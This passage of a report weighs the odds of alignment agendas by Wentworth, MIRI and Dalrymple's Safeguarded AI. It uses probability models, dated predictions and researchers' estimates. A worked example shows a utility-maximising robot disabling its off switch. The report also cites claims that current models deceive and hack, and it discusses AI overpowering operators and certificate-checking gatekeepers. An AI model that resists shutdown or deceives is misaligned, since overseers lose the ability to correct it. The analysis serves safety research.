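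His claim thus compares two uncertain durations, the time the plan needs and the time until AGI. A common model for such durations is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. It rules out negative durations and allows very long ones. If both durations are lognormal and independent of each other, then:

chance of finishing in time = Φ( ln(A / P) / √(s_A² + s_P²) )

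Here A and P are the medians of the time until AGI and the time the plan needs, and s_A and s_P are the standard deviations of the logarithms of those times. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre, so it exceeds one half exactly when its input is positive. The plan's odds are therefore better than even exactly when P is smaller than A, and the amount of uncertainty affects only how far from even they are.

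In this model, "better than 50/50" means only that the plan's median time, including the safety margin, is shorter than the median time to AGI. If the median for AGI is 12.5 years, Wentworth could have added almost 4.5 years to his 8-year figure and still claimed better than even odds.

The model assumes that the plan eventually works, because a lognormal duration is always finite. It leaves out the chance that the plan never works, perhaps because human values are not a natural abstraction or because AI systems have no single search process to retarget. Including that chance means multiplying the model's result by the probability that the plan can work at all. The table assumes a median of 12.5 years until AGI. For both durations, it assumes a spread in which one standard deviation doubles or halves the time.

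| Plan's median duration | Success in time if the plan is certain to work eventually | If it is 80% likely to work at all | If it is 60% likely to work at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 68% | 54% | 41% |
| 10 years | 59% | 47% | 35% |
| 12.5 years | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 16 years | 40% | 32% | 24% |

If the plan has an 80% chance of being able to work at all, its median time must be below about 9.1 years to give better than even odds, which cuts the room for a safety margin from 4.5 years to about one. At 60%, the median must be under 5 years. At 50% or less, the plan can't have better than even odds, however fast it is.

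Wentworth does not appear to have given a probability that the plan never works. He does offer a reason to think it is low. He works on problems that block many approaches at once, and he says his odds include variations on the plan and entirely different paths. But having several paths helps most when they would fail for different reasons. Wentworth works on abstraction because he thinks nearly every promising path depends on understanding it, so failing to understand it would block most of them.

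His expectations about AGI didn't fit a single smooth curve either. In a comment under *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he gave a 20–30% chance that AGI would arrive in about five years. He thought reaching human level would take roughly one more advance as big as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The previous two big shifts had come about five years apart, so another could be imminent. His median was longer because he expected the next shift to be harder, distrusted hype and thought unforeseen problems would mostly cause delays.

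Suppose there was a 25% chance that AGI was exactly five years away. Wentworth's inside view had by then dropped to 7 years, and with the spread used above, a plan with that median finishes within five years about 31% of the time. To have better than even odds overall, the plan would have to finish in time in more than 56% of the other cases. That's feasible with a median of 7 years, but every year of safety margin makes it harder.

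His fallback, if AGI looked 18 to 24 months away, was to stop extending the theory and build the best thing he could from what he understood. This is why he said that timelines barely affected his choice of work. Short timelines do lower his odds, however, because something built quickly from an incomplete theory is less likely to work.

### The predictions with dates

Nobody can score the main estimate yet, but Wentworth also made some predictions that fall due sooner.

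In 2021 Wentworth wrote that he expected, or hoped, to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability while he moved on. A year later he reported that this "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells that switch on and off. A more limited calculation had gone well in a network that generates images. Wentworth had also spent less time on the research than planned, because he had trained new researchers and accepted almost every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of the year.

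He nevertheless became slightly more optimistic in 2022, because progress felt consistent with his 8-year inside view and he had expected worse. This is weak evidence, since he was judging the 8-year estimate by the same gut feeling that produced it, and his one prediction with a date had failed. Wentworth noticed part of the problem, writing that theory advancing faster than expected while practice lags can be a sign that the theory is losing touch with reality, though he thought the difference was too small to worry about yet.

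In his second prediction, made in December 2022, Wentworth gave a 40% chance that alignment researchers would converge over the next one to two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks as their main work. He saw theorists, including Christiano, and interpretability researchers approaching the same problem from different directions. He didn't specify how to measure convergence, but it's hard to argue that it had happened by the end of 2024. Even in 2025, the hundreds of staff Arb Research counted were training models to behave better. A 40% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.16 on the simpler Brier scale, against 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Wentworth had thought convergence less likely than not, so the miss doesn't count heavily against him as a forecaster. But the lack of convergence was bad news for his plan, because he had said his optimism depended on the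 field settling on a shared approach.

The deadline for the third prediction is the end of 2026. In 2021 Wentworth predicted that work on agency and alignment would acquire a paradigm, an agreed set of questions and tools, within about five years, and he called this "crucial" to his reasoning. He expected at least to have a workable paradigm himself, but was less sure that others would adopt it. His approach was to study agents in general, from bacteria to markets, and he thought MIRI should have done the same instead of asking how to design a safe AI.

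With under three months left, the prediction looks likely to fail for the field as a whole. The personal version is harder to judge. At the end of 2025 Wentworth could list the open problems in some detail, which is part of what he meant by a paradigm, but he described natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far and called the search for the next one "wide open, very exploratory". His original inside-view estimate was about three years for the core concepts, with practical work mixed in, so he should have had most of them by around the end of 2024.

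### From better than even to below half

The stated odds did not change for three years. In January 2023, the Bayesian Conspiracy podcast episode *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023) still gave a probability greater than 50/50. Its description treated 10–15 years as the time in which people could align AI, although the number was originally Wentworth's median for the arrival of AGI. He also used it as the time needed to align AI at one point in his 2022 update. If both medians were 10–15 years, alignment would have about an even chance of coming before AGI, without counting the chance that the plan never works.

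The 2023 version argued for the plan at length without giving new overall odds. The main new development was the natural latents framework, which Wentworth preferred to his earlier mathematics because it tolerates approximation and doesn't require infinitely large systems. He and Lorell had also begun testing their ideas on an image generator and hoped to turn any success into a simple product to get feedback from customers.

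That project failed. At the end of 2024 Wentworth reported that they had spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that changed natural latents inside the network. They had learned very little from it and now considered it a fairly major mistake. He had also largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a paradigm. His probability of a good outcome had fallen as a result. He had no firm number, but it was "definitely below 50% now".

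This is the only revision of the headline figure that was found, and it gives the chance of a good outcome, which could also come from someone else's work or from alignment by default. If the plan's success would bring a good outcome, the plan's chance of success can't be higher than his lowered figure and is presumably smaller.

Wentworth wrote that he and Lorell would need to be roughly 3–4 times as productive to feel that they were basically on track, a remark that a commenter later quoted back to him under *The Plan − 2025 Update*. He considered the gain plausible but not easy. He estimated that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

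His timelines had meanwhile split further. If models in the style of OpenAI's o1 and o3 could learn to improve themselves, he expected that point within two to three years. His median guess was that they couldn't, in which case he thought about ten years was reasonable, and he expected that a slump in AI was likely within the next year or so. No slump had come by October 2026, which is some evidence for the shorter timeline. He thought a good outcome on the shorter timeline would probably require handing much of the alignment research to AI systems, and that people's understanding would limit how well they could direct and check that research.

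The 2025 update gives no odds. Wentworth wrote that the plan hadn't changed much, and that his main work had moved from extending natural latents to looking for whatever comes next. He described two ways to do this. One is to start with physical systems and work out which summaries suit them, as in the gas example. The other is to train several networks on the same kind of data and check whether they end up representing the same things. He considered the second less developed. No 2026 update was found, and his earlier reviews appeared in December.

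### Does the progress match the confidence?

One commenter on the 2025 update told Wentworth that he didn't seem to be making much progress compared with how close he had said he was. The commenter had read the early work on natural latents but had not followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024. They compared his method to a mistake Francis Bacon saw in Aristotle's followers, who jumped from a few particular cases to the most general principles. They thought the theory lumped together things that need separate treatment, such as a particular tree and the category "tree".

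A second commenter agreed, and estimated that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as this research had. They could imagine being persuaded that the number was nearer 1,000, but thought 100 very unlikely. They argued that nobody should expect a definitive theory soon if most of the subject is still unexplored. The first commenter strongly disagreed with the estimate of 10,000 and ranked Wentworth among the best thinkers on alignment, but still considered his progress small for someone who needed to be almost on track to solve the problem.

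Both also doubted that later steps of the plan could work at any date. The first argued that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like human ones, so an AI might contain no matching concept to find. The second objected to retargeting because they thought a mind's values are spread through its habits, drives and principles, with no single place to write in a new goal. Someone replied that people can easily work out what they would do if they had a different goal, so planning ability must be at least partly separable from goals.

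The second commenter accepted this for ten minutes of thought but not for a lifetime. They imagined editing a clever person so that they would keep working on one number theory problem while alone on an island for 50 years. Eventually the person would ask why they were bothering. Removing the capacity to ask such questions would probably ruin the mathematics too, because solving a hard problem requires deciding which questions are worth pursuing. After several hours on the puzzle, the commenter had found no edit that would work but was somewhat more hopeful that one existed.

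Wentworth does not appear to have replied to these comments. A year earlier, someone had asked him whether moving from theory to practice was proving harder than he had expected. He said it was about as hard as he had expected, and that he worried more that findings about today's networks would not apply to future ones. He also said that he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have predicted in 2020 for two people without much practical feedback. Both statements may be true, but they compare the results with what he expected two people to achieve, while the 2021 odds depended on a whole field joining in.

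## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and agent foundations

MIRI's leaders have given alignment a lower chance of being solved than Christiano or Wentworth have, and by 2022 they put it close to zero. Most of their estimates concern the whole field of alignment research or human survival, and few are about agent foundations specifically.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gives its history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Its main focus was agent foundations from 2013 until 2017, when it shifted to a different set of projects.

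### An agent that resists its off switch

Agent foundations is the study of how a goal-directed system would behave in principle, before anyone tries to train one. One of its problems is how to make sure people can switch off a system that maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values it assigns to possible outcomes. People want to be able to do this if something goes wrong, but the system usually has a reason to prevent it.

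A hypothetical robot values a delivered cup of coffee at 1 and everything else at 0. It will deliver the coffee unless somebody presses its off switch first, which has a 10% chance of happening. It can disable the switch, but doing so lowers its utility by 0.01.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90
- Disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The robot disables the switch. It needs no survival instinct to do so, because a robot that is off can't deliver coffee.

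An obvious fix is to reward the robot for shutting down when someone presses the switch. If that reward is r, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 + 0.1r, and getting someone to press it is worth r.

| Reward r | Leave it alone | Disable it | Get it pressed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 | Disables the switch |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Disables the switch |
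| 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leaves it alone |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.50 | Tries to get switched off |

The robot behaves well only if r is between 0.9 and 1, and that range exists only because disabling the switch reduces its reward. If a more capable robot lost only 0.0001 by disabling the switch, r would have to be between 0.999 and 1. The right value of r also depends on the robot's chance of success. If a faulty coffee machine makes delivery only 50% likely and r is 0.95, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.545, which is less than the reward for being switched off, so the robot would prefer to be switched off.

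Designers could set r automatically to whatever the robot would have expected to gain by carrying on. The robot would then lose nothing by being switched off, but it would have no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch's wire frayed, the robot wouldn't spend effort mending it, and if it built a second robot, it would have no reason to add a switch.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that MIRI looked for a consistent formula describing an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't seek it, and never found one. He compares training a powerful system to accept correction with training a system that understands arithmetic to make an exception and answer 555 for 222 + 222. The training might work on the problems it covers but would probably fail on unfamiliar ones. He considers the alternative, a system that wants exactly what people want and so needs no off switch,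 even less workable, because human values are too complicated to teach on a first attempt.

MIRI's failure to find a formula doesn't prove that none exists. And the problem applies to real AI systems only to the extent that they behave like the robot, which consistently chooses whatever best serves a fixed goal. Yudkowsky expects more capable systems to behave more like the robot.

### What MIRI's leaders said, from 2014 to 2026

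The earliest number found is from 2014, when Nate Soares, who later became MIRI's executive director, saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, as the Financial Times reported. His odds for humanity rose into double digits for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperation between key people impressed him. He lowered them again when the political situation worsened and he concluded that those people understood the problem less well than he had thought. Yudkowsky has recalled that survival once seemed about 50% likely, but did not say when. None of these figures was for the success of agent foundations.

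The projects that MIRI began in 2017 were mostly secret. Soares says they aimed at practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on methods like gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that this work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope in it" to keep it as their main effort. Part of the reason was that the work was too slow to be of much use before a deadline. He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself, but he and many colleagues still had some hope in the underlying theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a search for approaches with "better odds" of solving alignment, but no number was found for either set of odds.

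"Largely failed" was not a verdict on agent foundations, which MIRI continued to work on. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, discussed both programmes in a comment under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. They called the agent foundations work a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. They thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. They also said that when staff privately give a project an "X% chance of working out", the estimates seem "actually pretty calibrated". Calibrated estimates would be valuable evidence, but we found no list of the estimates and their outcomes.

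MIRI's public statements became much more pessimistic after 2020. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". In an April 2022 post, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He called survival unattainable and wrote that doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". A colleague explained, with the approval of Yudkowsky and Soares, that the post's title was an April Fool's joke and the zeros weren't literal, but that the pessimism was sincere.

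Not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's estimate. Five of its researchers had answered a survey about a year earlier, putting the probability of a disastrous outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of them therefore saw at least a 30% chance that things would turn out well, though five volunteers may not represent the whole staff.

In January 2024 Bourgon wrote that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought that policy efforts were also "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to succeed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the same change as growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more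 hope for agreements between governments.

A dissenting note in Bourgon's update argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Soares and Yudkowsky, by contrast, believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment until it had found ways to make people smarter.

In its fundraiser, MIRI (2025) says its work has moved from technical research to "raising an alarm". It repeats the central claim of Soares and Yudkowsky's book from that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". It adds that the situation is not hopeless, because people can still prevent the creation of superintelligence. MIRI still plans to grow, and *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that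 the organization has roughly tripled its reserves and can hire with much more confidence.

| Year | Wording | What the statement is about |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | "only a 5 per cent chance" | Anyone building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI |
| 2020 | "largely failed" | MIRI's own research begun in 2017 |
| 2022 | "from 0% to 0%" | Human survival |
| January 2024 | "very unlikely" | The alignment field making progress fast enough |
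| January 2024 | "very unlikely to save us" | Policy work leading to survival |
| 2025 | "will die" | Human survival, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods |

Other alignment research could succeed in time even if MIRI's own research fails, and humanity could survive even if all alignment research fails. For example, someone who thought governments might halt AI development could give alignment a 1% chance of succeeding in time and humanity a 20% chance of surviving. The 2025 claim is compatible with almost any probability of survival, because it doesn't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to build superintelligence.

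### Why the odds come out near zero

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could carry out a task big enough to stop anyone else from building a deadly one. He thinks alignment is possible, and writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He is pessimistic about solving the problem without that textbook, in the time available and at the first serious attempt.

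Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argues that if a misaligned system is powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. He sees this as the main source of the danger. Researchers can experiment safely on weaker systems, but he expects what works on them to fail on stronger ones. Some problems arise only in more capable systems. For example, a weak AI has no real opportunity to overpower its operators.

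Yudkowsky also expects a sharp gain in capability to break several safeguards at about the same time. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and their behaviour continued to serve that end even after the invention of farming. Then people rapidly developed new technology, including contraception, and used it to pursue other goals. He thinks capability carries over to new situations better than alignment does, because false beliefs get corrected when they lead to wrong predictions. A goal that matches the intended one in every test but differs elsewhere gets no such correction.

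The deadline makes the problem worse. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, so one careful company can't solve the problem by waiting or by building only a weak, harmless system. In 2022 he thought that even an agreement between all the powerful developers would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. MIRI now seeks roughly such a halt. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6.

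The effect of these difficulties on the odds depends partly on how many separate things must go right the first time. If each has an independent 80% chance of going right, the chance that all of them do is about 11% for ten things and about 1% for twenty. Yudkowsky doesn't make this calculation, and the chances are probably not independent, because a team that gets one hard thing right is more likely to get the next one right.

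Yudkowsky does offer a rule of thumb for plans in domains like this one. A scheme that even he thinks should definitely work may have "like a 50% chance" in practice, but one that seems to have a 40% chance really has a 0% chance. By that rule, Christiano's 10–20% from 2023 becomes zero, unless Christiano had already made the same correction. Yudkowsky compares alignment to building rocket prototypes and to computer security, but he gives no record of how often schemes that seemed 40% likely to work have succeeded, so the rule is his judgement and not an outside view in the narrow sense.

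The expectation that methods will break as capability rises is probably the most disputed part of the argument. The MIRI employee who commented on the fundraiser said in 2025 that current systems were already showing the deception and hacking that MIRI had predicted. The early appearance of these problems supports MIRI's prediction, but it also lets researchers study them while mistakes are survivable. Yudkowsky partly answered this point in 2022 by suggesting that deception may appear about as early as the average problem, in which case about half of the problems will appear later.

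### Soares against other people's plans, and Christiano's reply

In 2022 Soares applied this argument to several other researchers' proposals. He argued that none of them solved the problem of the "sharp left turn", his term for the moment when an AI's capabilities leap ahead and its alignment does not. His test case was an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This should be easier to build than an AI that does good, because diamond is a simple concept and the AI never has to accept correction. He thought researchers had basically no idea how to do even that. They could train a system to make diamond-like things in many settings, but he expected it to pursue something else after the leap.

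One of the proposals relied on training that nudges a system towards good behaviour at every step. Soares objected that many of the system's abilities would come from elsewhere, as many human abilities come from culture and textbooks rather than genes. He argued that training wouldn't have shaped the goals that came with those abilities.

Some of the researchers replied that Soares had misdescribed their work. Wentworth wrote that he had never spent much time on the project Soares attributed to him. Someone from ARC said that eliciting latent knowledge was not meant to solve the sharp left turn. Another commenter criticised Soares for arguing with imaginary paraphrases instead of quotations. Soares had acknowledged this flaw himself, and it makes his survey weaker evidence against each plan. But his main objection could still hold if plans that don't address the leap in capability stop working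 when it happens.

Christiano disagreed with Soares about method. He thought researchers should work on the hardest difficulties they could describe concretely, and not become too pessimistic about a direction until they could see fairly specifically where it got stuck. He thought Soares relied more on a rough intuition about where the hard part lies. Christiano would have agreed with him if they had examined many plausible approaches, seen each one fail and then introduced the sharp left turn to describe what the failures had in common, but he didn't yet see such a pattern.

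Wentworth asked what would happen if describing the problem concretely was itself the hard part. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples of the difficulty, show how it defeats particular approaches, and change one's mind if it turns out to arise somewhere else. He didn't mean "formalised". He added that he spends significant time looking for the best arguments that ARC's own plans will fail. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

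The disagreement greatly affects the odds because Soares's obstacle would defeat many plans at once. Richard Ngo, another researcher whose views Soares had paraphrased, put his credence in Soares's view at perhaps 20%. A plan might have a 10% chance of working if Soares is wrong and no chance if he is right. Someone with Ngo's credence would then give the plan an 8% chance (0.8 × 10%). Someone 95% sure that Soares is right would give it 0.5%, and would give ten such plans at most a 5% chance that at least one works.

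Yudkowsky was just as dismissive of ARC's prospects, writing in 2022 that Christiano's schemes had "no chance of working in real life" before somebody destroyed the world. But he had also named Christiano as one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, and thought something might go right if there were ten more like him. He admired the attempt, so his low estimate isn't a recommendation to stop.

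### Doubling the odds of survival

If survival is almost hopeless, a researcher may wonder why anyone should continue. Yudkowsky's answer in April 2022 was to measure a project by how much it raises the log-odds of survival. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the odds adds the same amount, which Yudkowsky counts as one bit of "dignity". Moving from 1% to about 2% doubles the odds, and so does moving from 50% to about 67%.

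| Chance of survival before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

These gains add the same amount of dignity, but the number of expected lives they save differs greatly. With 8 billion people alive, the gain in the first row is worth 8 million expected lives and the gain in the third about 650 million. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says he worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely because effort mattered most then.

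Log-odds are more useful for showing how small contributions add up. Seven doublings of the odds, or seven bits, would raise a 1% chance to about 56%, although the first would add less than one percentage point. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that many. He expects a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, followed by more bad news. But he thinks successful earlier work would leave people better placed to benefit if he is wrong about the problem in some way that makes it easier.

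He warned against assuming that the luck one hopes for will happen. People who reason "if this is false we're all dead anyway, so I'll assume it's true" seldom do it only once. If a plan rests on three such assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of being true, there is a one in a thousand chance that all three hold and the plan applies.

Jeffrey Ladish replied the same month in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. For the sake of argument, he accepted that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival. But he rejected "dying with dignity" as a way to do this, because he found the phrase depressing and thought it would make him less effective. His title refers to losing card players who plan around the few cards that could still save them. Both men recommend continuing to work even if the odds are very low, and disagree mainly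 about which attitude produces the best work.

### Researchers who gave no number

Vanessa Kosoy leads a separate programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to base alignment on the mathematics of how systems learn. She and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, one of its main results. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner spreads its belief over a list of possible worlds and can make serious mistakes if the real one isn't on the list, which is a serious weakness for any reasoner trying to understand a world more complicated than itself. Infra-Bayesianism lets the reasoner work with a set of probabilities and plan for the worst of them. If all it knows about a coin is that the chance of heads lies between 40% and 60%, it will pay up to 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads.

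In MIRI's 2020 review, Kosoy describes the framework as "opening the way towards applying learning theory" to problems that had seemed incompatible with it. This is a claim about what the mathematics can do. We found no estimate of the agenda's chance of producing aligned AI from her or from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has also worked on agent foundations at MIRI.

Their silence doesn't necessarily mean that they share Yudkowsky's pessimism, since a single probability may not suit research that can succeed without producing a complete method. The 2024 dissenting note proposed another use for agent foundations, as a source of theoretical frameworks to support safety standards and regulation. The work could succeed in that role even if Soares and Yudkowsky are right that nobody will solve alignment in time.

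## Provable safety: Safeguarded AI and related proposals

David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has estimated how long his plan for provable safety would take, but we found no estimate of its probability of success. In 2022 he thought the plan needed 5 to 10 years. By mid-2026, when he recorded The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening*, he thought it was too late for the plan's original purpose of stopping anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. He still considered the method technically feasible for narrower uses.

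Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", published the plan in December 2022 as the Open Agency Architecture. He later turned it into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research.

### How the scheme works

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) starts from the same limits of testing that concern ARC. He wants a "gatekeeper" to let an AI act only with a guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition.

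Suppose an AI has to design a controller that keeps a drone out of the airspace around an airport. In a much simplified version of the scheme, there are four steps:

1. People and AI systems write a mathematical model of the situation. The drone starts 10 metres outside the boundary. Each second there is a 20% chance that a gust pushes it one metre closer.
2. People specify what must not happen. The chance that the drone ever reaches the boundary has to be below 1 in 100,000.
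3. The AI proposes a controller that flies the drone one metre away from the airport in every second without a gust. It also supplies a certificate, which here is a danger score of 1/4ᵈ, where d is the distance to the boundary in metres.
4. A simple program, the verifier, checks the certificate.

The score is 1 at the boundary. Moving one metre away divides it by 4, and moving one metre closer multiplies it by 4, so its average change each second is:

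0.8 × ¼ + 0.2 × 4 = 1

The score therefore stays the same on average. If a score can't be negative and doesn't rise on average, its chance of ever reaching 1 is no greater than its starting value. The drone starts with a score of 1/4¹⁰, slightly less than one in a million, so the controller meets the specification.

The AI may have searched for a long time to find that score, but the verifier can check it with a line of arithmetic. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it found the score. Dalrymple lists several kinds of certificate that work roughly like this one, and hopes to extend them to controllers that contain neural networks. He also wants a backup controller with stronger guarantees to take over when the verifier can't approve the main one.

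### What is still missing

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, explains the original version of the plan. The plan's world model would have to cover everything through which a powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, at every scale from quantum chemistry upwards. Kolly and Segerie thought it would be among the most ambitious scientific projects in history. Dalrymple agreed, but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

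The first step needs a language that can combine many kinds of scientific model and express uncertainty that can't be reduced to a single probability. To express that uncertainty, Dalrymple turned to infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's framework. As far as Kolly and Segerie knew in 2023, nobody had run an infra-Bayesian simulation. In mid-2026 the programme's work on world models was still almost all theory, though Dalrymple said people were starting to implement it and expected some useful tools by the end of 2027.

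The specification doesn't have to capture all human values. Dalrymple compared this to protecting people's hearing, which can be done by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, without understanding music. He was optimistic about finding similar limits that would keep a powerful AI safe for a few weeks. Kolly and Segerie warned that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky.

The third step depends on AI that can write large parts of the model and then find proofs about the systems it designs. Kolly and Segerie reported that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. However, such checks worked only in simple settings for agents that act in an environment. The verifier is the most mature part, since mathematicians and programmers already use software that checks proofs. But in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of the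 programme's thesis, Ammann writes that today's tools were designed for humans, not for many AI systems working in parallel on far larger proofs.

### Dalrymple's durations and targets

When he published the plan in 2022, Dalrymple called its main hypotheses "quite plausible", especially compared with the assumptions behind other long-term hopes for AI safety. He thought the plan would work if its hypotheses were true. He also expected any false hypothesis to become apparent before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe.

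Many people thought Dalrymple's timeline of 5 to 10 years was far too short. He recalls that Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, expected the work to take 30 to 60 years and considered it hopeless. According to the roadmap that Kolly and Segerie published, the plan also required leading AI companies to commit to the approach by 2028 at the latest and an international consortium to be in place by 2029.

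The 2024 thesis does not appear to give a success probability or expected failure rate, but it does include numerical targets. Dalrymple wanted a scientific consensus that developers could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in less than 15 years by using frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. During that time, those systems would have to deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

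The targets matter because of a simple model in which two competitors each choose between guaranteed-safe and mainstream AI. If the safe route is slow and pays badly, neither wants to take it even if the other does. If it is fast and valuable enough, each does best by taking it as long as the other does too. The restrictions last T years, during which the competitors get a share s of the value of unconstrained AI. They get the full value afterwards. Dalrymple discounts future value by 5.33% a year, so:

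share of long-run value kept = s × (1 − gᵀ) + gᵀ, where g = 1/1.0533

| Case | T | s | Long-run value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| How he thought people saw the safe route in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 23% |
| The minimum targets | 15 years | 5% | 49% |
| How people would see it after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 54% |
| The reality after a successful programme | 10 years | 16.9% | 66% |

Dalrymple calculated the 66%, and the other figures come from the same formula. In this model, speed matters more than income. Starting from the minimum targets, raising the interim share from 5% to 20% increases the value kept from 49% to 57%, while finishing in 10 years instead of 15 increases it to 62%.

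The last two rows assume that the programme succeeds, so they don't indicate how likely that is. Dalrymple also argues that the "least confident" assumption about AI is a 50% chance of an accident, but he uses this as an input to the model, not a forecast.

He planned three demonstrations: a tool that let non-mathematicians write formal models, a certified controller that outperformed uncertified ones, and an organisation using such a system in practice. He thought any one of them would make the programme valuable, and all three together would show "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". Showing that path would come before achieving safe transformative AI.

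### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ARIA had planned to fund one large team to train AI systems for the scheme. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that, shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues it was "more likely than not" that they would select nobody. ARIA then cancelled the competition. This is the only probability found from Dalrymple about his own programme, and it concerns a funding decision.

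He had low expectations for the award because frontier AI had improved faster than he had predicted, and he thought ordinary development would soon produce many of the capabilities that the team was supposed to create. ARIA moved the £18 million to the modelling and proof-checking tools. Faster progress made the third step of the scheme easier but left less time for the other steps.

Dalrymple also came to see international agreement as less likely. His original plan required that everyone with a dangerous amount of computing power use his method or an equivalent one. In the 2026 interview he said this was no longer politically feasible, partly because of a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on foreign chipmaking machines, which Reuters had reported at the end of 2025. He thinks Chinese leaders have enough reason to believe in the project that they won't agree to slow down, even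 if it ends up failing.

Dalrymple announced his departure from ARIA in April 2026, and Nora Ammann now leads the programme. In her thesis, she gives the same two reasons for the change of direction and makes cybersecurity the first application. The programme, due to end in 2027, now aims to improve society's resilience by making formal verification much faster and cheaper, with AI doing most of the work.

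| Date | Dalrymple's words | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "5 to 10 years" | The time needed to develop the method |
| 2022 | "quite plausible" | The plan's main hypotheses |
| November 2025 | "more likely than not" | ARIA choosing no team for the machine-learning award |
| January 2026 | "may not have time" | The world preparing for the risks of advanced AI |
| Mid-2026 | "too late" | The method being ready to prevent dangerous superintelligence |
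| Mid-2026 | "less than five percent" | An AI catastrophe |

The January statement comes from a Guardian interview reported in *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI* (Milmo, 2026). Dalrymple gives the last figure mainly because recent AI models have impressed him with their wisdom, not because provable safety is going well. He expects there to be many aligned AI systems, which could use formal proofs to cooperate against rogue ones. He therefore considers the danger low, even though he has given up on the strategy he designed to prevent it.

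The estimate of 5 to 10 years may still be right, since that period runs from 2027 to 2032 and he considers the theoretical work to be on schedule. But he changed his view of when the world would need the method, and thought it would have to be ready by mid-2026.

### The only route and a likely route

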